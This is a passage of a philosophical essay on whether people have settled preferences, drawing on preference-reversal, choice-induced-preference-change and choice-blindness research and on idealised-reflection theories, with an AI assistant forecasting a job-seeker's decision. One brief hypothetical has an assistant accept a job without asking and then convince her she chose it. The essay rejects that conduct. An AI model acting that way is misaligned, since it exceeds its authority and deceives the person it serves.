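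*The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), by James Cox and Grether, is the main evidence for this with bets. They had people price bets in repeated auctions. After five rounds, the bids generally agreed with people's choices, and reversals in the predicted direction were no longer more common than the opposite kind. People who priced bets five times without a market did not get the same results, so repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough.

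People in a market can also learn to agree with one another without discovering what they want. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which people bid the amount they would accept to hear an unpleasant sound. Some groups had first considered hearing it for 10 cents, and others for a dollar. Over nine rounds, bids converged within each group but not between the two kinds of group. The average payment for a sound was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. If experience uncovers preferences that already exist, people with different starting points should end up making roughly the same bids. This is the right test for Plott's hypothesis, but given the failed replication with sounds, I wouldn't put much weight on this one result.

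In his 2008 paper *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?*, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson defended pre-existing preferences in another way. He argued that people also have inherent preferences, which are fairly lasting, do not depend on the context of a choice and may lie dormant until someone meets the right object. A shopper may take the medium pillow only because it sits between a soft one and a firm one, but the shop's display has little to do with how well she sleeps on it. People also sometimes immediately like a new kind of product with features they had never thought about, which is hard to explain if preferences come only from context. But Simonson's inherent preferences are narrower than an all-things-considered ranking of options. Ana may have a lasting disposition to enjoy laboratory work, and another to enjoy her parents' company, without having any ranking of the two posts.

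*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) reports that most researchers take a middle position: people construct preferences when they are new to a kind of product and develop more stable ones with experience. But remembering past purchases does not always make preferences more stable. In one of the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, some students first wrote down what they had paid for similar items, and the random numbers affected their offers about as much as other students' offers. The numbers had more effect when they covered the range of prices people might plausibly pay. Few students would pay even $25 for a box of chocolates, so it made little difference whether the number was 25 or 75.

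These results fit the idea that people have settled preferences between some options but not others. Ana would certainly take either post over unemployment, and she would turn down the hospital if it offered a tenth of the pay. But she may not yet have a settled preference between the two offers she actually has.

### Predicting an answer for every setting

A constructed preference can be predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to produce reversals and predicted their direction. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to the form of the question and some randomness in people's choices, and a preference model could include both. Given information about a person and the form of the question, it would predict her answer.

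Such forecasts might be better for groups than for individuals. Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that existing measures do not reliably show who is more easily swayed by an irrelevant number. If deliberation is partly random, as in decision field theory, even the best forecast may be a probability such as 77%.

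Suppose Ana's assistant overcame these problems. It correctly predicts that she would choose the research post after a day in the laboratory, and the hospital after Sunday lunch with her parents. It also knows what she will be doing before she replies on Friday, so it can forecast her reply. But the question of which post she prefers isn't about her choice in any particular setting. Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty was that several rankings can fit all of a person's behaviour. Here no single ranking of the two posts fits all of Ana's choices, and listing her choices in more settings would only describe the conflict in more detail.

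We can easily discard some settings. A social security number has no bearing on the value of a keyboard, so an answer that depends on one deserves no special weight. But lunch with her parents and a day in the laboratory each remind Ana of something that matters to her, so we can't discard them as easily. On Plott's hypothesis, we would favour the answer she settles on with practice, but she is unlikely to move abroad often enough to get that practice. Averaging her answers across settings would require someone to decide how much weight to give the lunches relative to the days in the laboratory. Others would correct her answers for bias and ignorance, but they would need a standard for what counts as a correction.

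If Ana's answer in one setting has no more authority than her answer in another, there may be no fact on Thursday about which post she prefers. It doesn't follow that choosing one would make it more valuable. People also construct an answer when they name a price, so these experiments don't show that choosing has a special role. The student who agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary wine may be guided by that decision when she prices the next bottle, and perhaps she will even come to like the wine more because she chose it. These effects of her choice don't show that the wine was worth $25 to her, or that she has any reason to stick to her price once she learns how she arrived at it. Likewise, a gap in Ana's ranking would explain why the assistant can't find her preference, but it leaves open whether her own decision would add anything that a coin toss would not.

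## Does choosing an option make people like it more?

After Ana signs for the research post, she may well like it more than she did on Thursday, and like the hospital less. Psychologists use the term "choice-induced preference change" for a change in how much someone likes an option that is caused by choosing or rejecting it. They usually measure it with ratings, so "preference" in these studies means liking, which is narrower than a ranking of options all things considered. It is hard to show that the choice causes the change, because the choice is also evidence of what the person already liked.

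### Brehm's experiment and two explanations

The psychologist Jack Brehm published the first of these experiments in 1956. People rated a set of items, chose between two of them, and then rated the whole set again. When the two items started with similar ratings, the chosen one tended to go up and the rejected one down. The spread is the total amount by which the two ratings move apart. If someone rates two posters 6 each, chooses one, and then rates it 7 and the other 5, the spread is 2. Easy choices, between an item people liked and one they didn't, typically produced less spread.

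Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) attributes this to discomfort. Someone who has just turned down a good poster is uneasy because she gave up qualities she wanted. She relieves the unease by thinking less of the poster she rejected and more of the one she chose. An easy choice leaves little unease to relieve. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which doesn't depend on unease, holds that people often infer their own attitudes from what they do, as an onlooker would. Someone who notices that she took the Monet treats her choice as evidence and concludes that she must like Monet.

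The two theories predict nearly the same behaviour. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate participants in Brehm's experiment. Some simulated participants looked for conflicts among their attitudes, beliefs and actions, while others asked what their actions implied about them. Both kinds reproduced Brehm's pattern, whereas a language model with neither procedure did not. But the researchers adjusted the simulations by hand until the effects were stable, so the result shows only that either process could produce the pattern.

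Dissonance theory also predicts that people who freely agree to write an essay against their own opinion will move towards the essay's view more than people who feel they had no choice. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) discusses an unsuccessful attempt by many laboratories to reproduce this classic effect. The failure makes the discomfort explanation less secure, though it doesn't refute Brehm's result.

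### A spread without any change

Chen and Risen raised a more basic objection in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), where they showed that Brehm's design can produce a spread in people whose preferences never change.

Suppose a man's true values for two snacks are 60 and 50, and these stay fixed. His ratings vary a little, and the first time he happens to rate both snacks 55. An experimenter sees the equal ratings and asks him to choose between the snacks. He picks the one he values more 75% of the time. When he rates them again, his second ratings average 60 and 50 because his errors cancel out.

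| He picks | Chance | First ratings (chosen, rejected) | Average second ratings (chosen, rejected) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better snack | 75% | 55, 55 | 60, 50 | +10 |
| The worse snack | 25% | 55, 55 | 50, 60 | −10 |

The average spread is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points, although the man's liking for each snack has not changed. His first ratings did not show that he liked one snack more than the other, and his choice helped to reveal it.

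The older control groups didn't solve this. Researchers often compared choosers with people who rated the items twice without choosing, but they first dropped the choosers who had picked the item they rated lower, about a quarter of the total. They couldn't drop the matching people from the control group, because nobody knew who in it would have picked the lower-rated item.

Chen and Risen's remedy was to have the control group choose too, but only after rating everything twice. Their choice comes too late to affect either rating, yet it reveals as much about what they already preferred as an earlier choice would. In the snack example, this group would also show a spread of 5. If people who chose after the first rating and before the second showed a spread of 8, choosing would account for the other 3.

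They tried this with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had placed seventh and ninth. The spread was 2.20 places for students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after it, a difference that could easily be chance. However, each student made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the chosen prints, so any single choice mattered little. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they picked. The spreads were 1.94 and 0.94 places, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

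Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, checked the argument by simulation. They gave simulated participants fixed preferences, added random error to their ratings, and ran the experiment 10,000 times. Hard choices produced a clear spread, while easy choices produced almost none, because when someone has rated one item far above another, her choice adds little information to her ratings. Rating error alone can therefore produce the difference between hard and easy choices that researchers had long taken as support for dissonance theory.

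Chen and Risen also offered a theorem that fixed preferences always produce a positive spread under three mild assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), disproved it with a model that meets the assumptions but can produce a negative spread. A negative spread can arise if, for example, the man's true values are 56 and 54 but he first rates the snacks 60 and 50. His second ratings will average 56 and 54, so if he picks the better snack, the gap shrinks from 10 to 2, a spread of −8. If he picks the other, the spread is +8. If he picks the better one 75% of the time, the average spread is −4.

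Alós-Ferrer and Shi still consider Brehm's design flawed, but they argue that decades of positive spreads probably reflect something real, since rating errors need not always produce a positive spread. Their argument is less reassuring about studies that offered people equally rated items, because they also proved that the theorem holds in that case.

### The effect that remains

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies without the flaw, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which is between small and medium by the usual conventions. They found no sign that unpublished studies with null results explained the effect. Izuma and Murayama's earlier average, from only four studies, was 0.26.

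*Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* (Lee and Daunizeau, 2020) gives an idea of how much Brehm's method exaggerated the effect of choosing. In the study, 123 people rated 108 sweet snacks twice and chose between pairs of them. The spread was 5.03 points when the choices came between the two ratings and 2.64 when they came after both. So about half of the spread that Brehm's method would have reported appeared even when choosing could not have influenced the ratings, as in Chen and Risen's second experiment.

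Drift in people's tastes is a poor explanation of why the other group shows more spread than the control group. Tastes do drift during an experiment. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024), people who saw the same pair of snacks twice were less likely to repeat their choice the longer the gap between viewings. But drift should, if anything, make the control group's spread larger, because that group chooses closer in time to the second rating than to the first, so its choices should agree better with the second.

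An effect of this size will mostly matter when people like the options about equally. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) observe in *Preference Change Through Choice* that no amount of dissonance would make anyone prefer death to cake. Likewise, if Ana chose unemployment, she would be unlikely to come to like it.

The effect may not depend on an adult's self-image or long experience of making decisions. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* (2020) describes seven experiments with 189 infants too young to talk. Each baby first chose one of two toys, and the researchers later offered the rejected toy alongside a new one (Medical Xpress, 2020). Babies reliably chose the new toy, but not when a researcher had decided which toy they got first.

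Chen and Risen had already criticised a similar design, which other psychologists used with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Suppose a child picks A over B and then has to choose between B and a new item, C. Three rankings fit her first choice: A–B–C, A–C–B and C–A–B. Two of them put C above B, so she should reject B about two-thirds of the time even if her preferences are fixed. The four-year-olds took the rejected item 37% of the time, close to the one-third this predicts. Letting an adult make the first choice is not an adequate control, because it removes both the child's act of choosing and the information about her tastes.

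Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) answered by having children choose without seeing the items and giving monkeys only the illusion of a choice. They still found the effect, though Izuma and Murayama think other shortcomings make those findings hard to interpret. The infant study also reports ruling out both existing tastes and an attraction to novelty. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of it, so the claim about infants is less secure than the one about adults.

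### Before the choice or after it?

In Festinger's theory, liking changes after the choice. Lee and Daunizeau suggest that much of the change happens earlier, while people are still deciding, so they "may simply be choosing what they have come to like". In their account, someone facing a hard choice reconsiders each option, and her estimates of how much she likes them shift until she is confident enough to choose.

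Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, illustrate the idea with a chocolate bar and an orange. A person rates both highly because both taste good. Taste doesn't help her choose between them, so she thinks about her health and takes the orange. She is still thinking about health when she rates the snacks again, so she now rates the orange higher.

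To test the idea, Lee and Daunizeau also asked people how certain they were of each rating and how confident they were in each choice. If people change their ratings to relieve discomfort, the change should be largest after choices they feel unsure about. If they refine their estimates until they can choose with confidence, larger changes should accompany more confident choices and less certain first ratings. The results matched both predictions of the refinement account. Lee and Daunizeau admit that nobody had derived such predictions from dissonance theory before, so its defenders could dispute them.

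Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tried to measure the change as it happened. In an online experiment with 178 people, one group made their choices by rating the two snacks side by side, without clicking on a favourite. These ratings already showed the spread, which had partly faded by the time people rated each snack on its own again. This shows that ratings can move apart without people first announcing a choice. It is weaker evidence that the change comes before the decision, because someone could have silently settled on one snack and then moved the sliders to match.

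If discomfort after the choice changes Ana's liking, her signature on Friday helps to cause what she feels on Saturday. If refinement before the choice changes it, her thinking on Wednesday and Thursday shapes her liking, and the signature is evidence of the result, as the evidential view holds. An assistant that relied on what she said on Monday could then be wrong about what she likes on Friday because it had missed some of her thinking, not because signing changed her liking. Both processes may well occur, and the spread that remains after the choice could include both lasting refinement and later rationalising.

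### Liking what one never chose

Another way around Chen and Risen's objection is to make people believe they chose something when they didn't. *Does pupil dilation indicate cognitive dissonance and strength of attitude change?*, by Fries and Mathôt, describes a 2010 experiment in which Tali Sharot and colleagues did this. People thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up too fast to read, but they saw only meaningless symbols. The computer then showed two destinations they had rated equally and marked one as their choice. Their ratings of that destination rose. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, this did not happen when people believed a computer had made the choice.

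Fries and Mathôt found no effect when they repeated the experiment, but they analysed only 18 people, several of whom said they hadn't felt they were choosing. *Spreading of Alternatives Without a Perception of Choice*, a working paper by Munz, Greenberg and Morwitz (2024), reports a spread even in people who neither chose nor thought they had. If so, believing that one has chosen may be just one of several triggers.

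In choice blindness experiments, people choose one item and then receive another. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People noticed at most a third of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only at the end, and in the other cases they explained a choice they had not made.

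When people saw the same pairs again, they picked their original face 93.3% of the time if there had been no swap, but 56.6% of the time after a swap. For swaps they hadn't reported, the figure was 43.8%, so they picked the face they had first rejected more than half the time. Looking at a face for longer can make it seem more attractive, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which some people held the rejected face for ten seconds with no deception. Those people stuck with their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% after a swap.

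Johansson and colleagues conclude that when people believe they chose an option, the belief changes their preference, whether or not it is true. They favour Bem's explanation over Festinger's, partly because an eye-tracking study found that people's pupils, which widen with surprise, did not widen at swaps they failed to report. These people seemed to feel no conflict that needed resolving.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found otherwise in two computer versions with 64 people, one using photographs and the other faces. Pupils widened at swaps whether or not people reported them, and many participants later indicated that they had noticed swaps and kept quiet. This removes one of the main reasons for preferring Bem's theory here. It also suggests another explanation for the earlier results, that some people knew about the swap, went along with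 it, and later chose the same face to be consistent.

That reading probably doesn't explain everything. A card trick is more convincing than a wrong picture on a screen, and people who reported a swap returned to their original face 82.5% of the time. But the people who kept quiet may have been those who cared least which face they got. Choice blindness therefore gives some support to the idea that a false belief about what one chose can change what one likes, though how often this happens is uncertain.

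### Could a model forecast the change?

A preference model could allow for the average effect by adding a little to its forecast of how much Ana will like whichever post she takes. Forecasting how far a particular person will shift is harder. In *Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language* (Varadarajan, Mahwish and colleagues, 2025), 502 people wrote about a difficult decision they had made, then rated features of a job, such as its salary and commute, chose between two job offers and rated the features again. About 77% shifted towards the job they had chosen. The study had no group that chose after both ratings, so some of that shift may have been the artefact.

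The researchers used the essays to predict which of four patterns each person would show. The patterns combined the direction of the shift with whether an added detail about the job's location had influenced the choice. Their best models scored 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. That score is weak evidence that the essays helped with prediction. One of those models used only how often people gave causal explanations, and no group differed from the others on that measure by more than 0.29 standard deviations. Two-thirds of participants also showed the same pattern, so if all four patterns are scored together, a model can reach about 0.81 without using the essays, by assigning everyone the same probability for each pattern. Better models may predict more accurately, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the change is unpredictable in principle.

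The change in liking also doesn't give a choice any authority. If Ana's assistant accepted the hospital post without asking her, and later convinced her that she had accepted it herself, she might come to like the hospital more, but the assistant would still have had no right to accept. Knowing on Thursday that she will like whichever post she takes a little more doesn't help Ana decide either, because it counts about equally for both.

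## Is there a fact about what a person would want after full reflection?

A defender of the evidential view can accept that Ana's choices depend on the setting and still hold that there is a fact about what she prefers. On this view, the assistant should try to work out what she would prefer if she were well informed, consistent and free of error. What she would pick after lunch with her parents is only imperfect evidence of that.

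### Correcting what people want

Peter Railton gave a well-known version of this idea in 1986. His character Lonnie feels ill on a trip abroad and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him worse while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows everything about the first one's body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Railton holds that what is good for Lonnie is what this adviser would want him to want. The adviser need not be thirsty himself, because he is choosing what to want for the real Lonnie. Theories of this kind are called full-information accounts of a person's good. They suit the evidential view because the facts that fix the adviser's answer, such as the state of Lonnie's body, exist before Lonnie orders a drink.

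Economists have a similar idea. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want policymakers to steer people towards what they would have chosen with full attention and information and no limits on their reasoning or self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, examine several such proposals. In one, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor estimates how far the patient misweighs probabilities and how much he dreads losses, sets both tendencies to zero, and works out what the patient would then have chosen. Economists call this kind of correction preference purification.

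In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would wish for if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called this coherent extrapolated volition. In his simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so the AI should give him box B. Yudkowsky recognized that people's extrapolated wishes might conflict or diverge widely, and he wanted the AI to act on them only where they agreed.

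### The rational person inside

Lonnie and the man with the boxes have both made a mistake about facts, and it is easy to say what correcting it would involve. It is harder to say what correction would involve when people ask a high price for a mug they already own. In the experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, the median valuation was $7.12 for owners and $3.12 for students choosing between a mug and money, but we can't tell from these figures whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

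Their main example is Joe, who takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter and fruit when it puts fruit there. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has all of Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and willpower. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. If these facts don't determine which is better, all things considered, and he feels drawn to whichever is in front, he makes no error in reasoning by taking it. His choices may then depend on the display just as Joe's do. We could insist that a rational person must have a complete ranking, but then SuperReasoner would have to invent one, so it wouldn't be a ranking Joe already had.

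Infante and colleagues conclude that purification models each person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. Psychologists can explain how a display draws Joe's attention, and how attention affects the weight he gives to health or pleasure, without assuming that he has a correct set of underlying weights.

Daniel Hausman replied that we can often tell what someone's corrected preference is without supposing any inner agent. On his view, if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he would prefer the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe may regret the cake when standing in front of a mirror, but in the cafeteria he would equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking him which regret reflects his true self doesn't help, because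 his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

I think Hausman is right if Joe regrets the cake wherever we ask him, and otherwise Infante and colleagues are right. They accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. So purification can still work in some cases, but their objection means we can't assume that correcting errors will always leave one ranking.

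The welfare economist Bernheim gives up that assumption but keeps much of the practice. He doubts that people have "true preferences" in their heads for someone to recover, but he thinks we can still identify mistakes by asking whether a person understood what she was choosing. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. It holds pears, and she would rather have the apples in the red box. We can set that choice aside without claiming to know better than Norma which fruit she should like. If her well-informed choices still conflict, Bernheim accepts the conflict. When the price someone would take for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how we ask, he concludes that she gains between $3 and $5 from owning it and doesn't try to narrow the range. Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) defends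 this kind of approach against Sugden's criticism.

An assistant that followed Bernheim could warn Ana that she had misread the length of the research contract. If she understood both offers and still favored different ones on different days, it would have to tell her that neither was clearly better by her own standards.

### Many ways to reflect

Thinking for longer might not settle what Ana wants. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. He finds it hard to say which idealised version that is.

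He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in a particular place in its code. Its designers could make it far better informed and check that the goal stayed the same. Human values are not stored separately from the rest of our minds. Reflection is also supposed to turn conflicting attitudes into coherent values, so we can't judge a method of reflection by whether it preserves the values we started with.

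Suppose a certain novel contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it will probably consider it brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. Carlsmith considers what could determine whether her full reflection includes reading the novel.

Knowing all the facts might not determine what a person would want after full reflection. Giving her full information may not be neutral, since the order in which she learns things could affect what she ends up wanting. Even when she knows everything, she will have to decide how much weight to give a simple principle when it clashes with a strong intuition, and she can't decide that from the facts alone.

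The standard for full reflection might come from a person's current views about how to reflect. But she may be as torn about those views as about everything else, and they could be mistaken. Some people would willingly adopt a method that locked in their errors at the start.

The standard for good reflection might come from what the person herself would think about reflection if she were idealised. This is circular, because we would first need to know which idealised version of her to ask. The test is also too easy to pass, because someone who became an egoist by reading a novel will approve of having read it.

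Carlsmith concludes that a person has to choose which of her possible selves to trust, and that she partly creates her values by choosing. He admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from picking at random. This gap matters because, as with constructed preferences, the lack of a settled answer doesn't show that choosing creates one. Chang's theory of commitment is an attempt to fill it. Carlsmith also grants that the possible selves may agree about a lot. For example, hardly any version of Ana would devote her life to eating bricks, so she would be making a mistake if she did.

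Two philosophers had already questioned whether anyone could be fully informed in the required sense. David Sobel argued in 1994 that an adviser who compares possible lives has to know what each is like from the inside, and that someone who knows everything can't know some lives this way, such as the life of an Amish woman who has no idea what other lives are open to her. If the adviser lived through the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how he experienced the later ones. If he forgot each life before starting the next and then remembered them all at once, we would have no reason to expect him to reach a stable verdict. He might also regard an ordinary human life as we regard life after severe brain damage, and wish that his actual self were dead.

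Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A timid person who tries a bold person's life doesn't learn what that life is like for someone bold. To appreciate every life, a fully informed version of a person, acting as her adviser, would need traits that she lacks. The more of these traits the adviser acquires, the less obvious it is that she should listen to the advice.

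Someone who thinks there is a fact about what a person would want after reflection can require less than full information. For example, Ana, who is comparing two jobs, could spend a week at each workplace without becoming someone else. This answer works when a person can try the options and remain much the same, but not when trying an option changes her.

### Becoming a parent

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches someone what something is like, in a way nothing else could, and also changes her core preferences. Her best-known example is having a first child. Strohmaier and Messerli set out her argument in *Preference Change*. To choose rationally in the standard way, a woman would have to assign a utility to being a parent. Paul thinks she should do this by imagining the life from the inside, which she can't do until she is living it. Paul also doesn't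 think statistics about other parents are detailed enough to show how it will be for her. She suggests that the woman decide instead based on whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she will become.

Several philosophers reply that one can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Paul herself accepts that people can know an amputation without anaesthetic would be terrible without having to imagine it. Richard Pettigrew proposes using other people's reports. If 40% of parents who resemble the woman put the utility of having children at 2 and 60% put it at 4, her own expected utility is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, and she can compare that with her estimate for a life without children. Yoaav Isaacs objects that the calculation assumes one person's 4 means the same as another's, which standard utility theory doesn't guarantee.

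Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli point out that the woman may not need to know what parenthood feels like. Suppose she gives 40% of the weight to her partner's wishes, which wholly favour a child, 35% to money, which favours neither side, and 25% to the unknown experience. Leaving the experience out, having a child scores 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, the score for not having one would only rise to 0.425. Most people they surveyed gave the experience too little weight to prevent a decision. Critics suspect that people did so because the experience is hard to judge, not because it matters little to them.

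There is also evidence that these choices are less special than Paul thinks. Strohmaier and Messerli report a comparison of studies that found people mispredicted their future happiness about as often for transformative experiences as for others. A preference model with records of thousands of similar parents might predict the woman's feelings more accurately than she can by imagining them. I find this a fairly convincing answer to the worry that she can't know how she will feel, but it doesn't establish whose feelings she should base the choice on.

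Suppose she wants to go on travelling with her partner, and expects that if she had a baby she would be glad to have settled down. A perfect model forecasts how she would rate each life out of 10:

| Who is rating | Travelling | Having a child |
|---|---|---|
| The woman now | 8 | 5 |
| The woman in ten years, without a child | 8 | 4 |
| The woman in ten years, with a child | 3 | 9 |

She will be glad later whichever she chooses. On Isaacs's view, she should go by her present ratings, so she should travel. Pettigrew would rate each life by a weighted average of how she sees it now and how she would see it while living it. With equal weights, travelling gets 8 and having a child gets (5 + 9)/2 = 7. If her present self has only a fifth of the weight, having a child gets 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2, which beats travelling. Having a child wins whenever the present self's weight is below a quarter,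 and forecasting her ratings can't determine what the weight should be. Asking a fully informed version of her doesn't settle it either. That version would have to know what it is like to love her own child, and learning this may already have given her the mother's ratings.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often move gradually towards values they only partly understand, rather than jumping from one set of values to another. A student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music can't yet hear what is good about it, so she keeps herself going with the prospect of a good grade. Callard thinks the student is still acting for a reason, which she will grasp properly only if she succeeds. The values she is trying to acquire set the standard for her present efforts. Someone may similarly spend years growing into a parent, starting well before a child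 is born.

If the woman is already trying to become a person who would love family life, then on Callard's account the ratings of the mother she hopes to be should carry more weight. The account is less helpful if she is not yet aiming at either life. It also seems to need some standard besides the later self's approval, since a person can train himself to enjoy humiliating others and be pleased with the result.

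### If reflection converges, and if it doesn't

Suppose that every sensible way of informing Ana and letting her think leads her to the research post. Most of the evidential view then holds. There is a fact on Thursday about what she would want after reflection, her signature on Friday is fallible evidence of it, and the assistant might know it before she does. But the fact is about what she *would* prefer, and she might not prefer it yet. She could also reject that preference. When a friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might be a villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to disown that self.

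If sensible ways of reflecting lead Ana to different posts, the evidential view still applies to her mistakes and to whatever those ways of reflecting agree on. The assistant can tell her that she has misread the contract, and that no version of her would choose unemployment. But there is no single answer for it to predict. Suppose it simulates a hundred ways for her to reflect, and sixty of them end with her choosing the research post. It would be wrong to report that she probably prefers that post, with odds of 60%, because there is no hidden fact for the odds to describe. As with averaging her answers across settings, the result depends on which ways of reflecting the assistant included and how much weight it gave each one.

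## Can a forecast of someone's decision settle it for them?

On Thursday evening the assistant tells Ana that she will almost certainly take the research post. Its forecasts have usually been right, so she believes it. She still has to reply by Friday, and it isn't obvious that the forecast has brought her any closer to choosing.

### Finding out and making up one's mind

People ask "What do I want?" in two senses. Moran (2007), in *Replies to Critics*, calls the question theoretical when someone is trying to discover a desire she already has, and deliberative when she is trying to work out what to desire. A forecast is evidence, so it can answer the theoretical question, but she answers the deliberative question by forming a desire. In Moran's example, someone wonders how to handle a friend and concludes that, on balance, he doesn't want to pass on what a reader said about the friend's manuscript.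 That conclusion is his desire, so he needn't take a further step to bring the desire about, as he would if he were deciding what another person should want.

Beliefs work similarly. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, point out that you search your memory when someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, but think about the weather when they ask whether you believe it is raining now. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about your belief to the question about the rain. When Ana asks herself which post she wants, she normally thinks about laboratories and parents, and hardly at all about her own psychology.

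Even perfect self-knowledge would not make Ana's decision for her. In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer retells Moran's thought experiment about a woman who knows her own mental states completely and accurately but may have no power to affect them. She would know her own mind only as a telepath might know a stranger's. Ana would be in much the same position if she did nothing but read forecasts. The forecast would probably also turn out wrong, because the assistant expects her to weigh her reasons and then sign, and she would not sign if she stopped thinking and just waited for Friday.

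If Ana adopted the decision the assistant predicts and spent the evening on something else, she would be using the forecast as advice. That seems sensible for a choice of lunch, but the quality of the advice depends on why the assistant predicts that decision. She has some evidence of which option her reasons support if the assistant expects her to find the research more important, but none if it expects her to be too tired on Friday to read the hospital's offer again. She has to decide which kind of forecast she has and whether to follow it, so she still has to deliberate.

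### Judging what one wants most

McGeer describes self-knowledge of this kind as "maker's knowledge". A person can speak with authority about her own mind because she shapes it, even if she doesn't observe it especially well. When Ana tells her sister that she wants the research post, she is partly making a commitment. Her sister will expect her to act accordingly or explain herself, and Ana learns to expect the same of herself. If her behaviour stops matching what she said, she can take back her words or change her behaviour, whereas a forecaster who noticed the mismatch could only revise the forecast.

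Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, gives a more detailed account of how a judgement could help to make itself true. His subject is the strength of desires, which is narrower than all-things-considered preference. He thinks a desire's strength depends both on how far it moves someone to act and on how intensely she feels about getting what she wants. One can be strong while the other is weak. One of his characters would be delighted to find her office clean but never cleans it, and she walks through the rain for a coffee she will barely enjoy. Baker can't say which she wants more, because motivation and feeling have no common scale. He expects the same problem with large decisions, such as choosing a career.

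Baker compares Ana with a judge who must decide whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers skateboards. The written law may leave this open. The judge may mean only to report what the law requires, but police and lawyers then follow the ruling, and that is part of what makes it the law. If Ana judges that she wants the research post most, she will plan around it and make an effort when she wavers. Being disposed to do these things is part of wanting something most. Baker thinks that in a rational person, the judgement itself is part of what makes the desire stronger. In someone less rational, the judgement may be false at first and gradually strengthen the desire until it becomes true.

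Such a judgement isn't a forecast. A smoker can judge that he most wants to quit and still expect to light a cigarette tonight. Baker contrasts his view with that of the philosopher David Velleman, who holds that intentions are predictions that people fulfil because they want to understand themselves.

An awkward consequence of Baker's account, though, is that Ana's belief about what she wants could shape her desires wherever she got it. Suppose her desires are unsettled, and the assistant tells her that she wants the research post most. If she accepts this as a discovery about herself, her new belief could organise her desires just as a conclusion of her own would, and the assistant would have helped to create the fact it reported. So Baker's argument supports the idea that self-judgement partly constitutes desire, but it doesn't show that the judgement has to begin with the person who has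 the desire.

### Do these accounts overrate reflection?

Critics complain that Moran makes it sound as if people reason their way to every attitude. He replies that reason covers more than explicit argument. A dancer following the music is using reason, because she is trying to get something right and can correct herself. He also accepts that some attitudes don't respond to deliberation, and that a smoker may need outside help to stop. But Moran says that someone working on himself in this way has to wait and see whether it succeeds, so he can't yet speak with first-person authority about the result.

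McGeer thinks this still asks too much, and calls Moran a "deliberative purist". Her counterexample is Farebrother, the vicar in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. He loves Mary Garth, who has promised to marry his young friend Fred if Fred reforms. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. Farebrother knows this, so he tells Fred about the temptation, which makes it harder to give in. He treats his own weakness as a fact to manage, much as an observer might, and McGeer admires him for it. She also warns that people whose attitudes always follow their reasoning may be good at reasoning themselves into whatever suits them.

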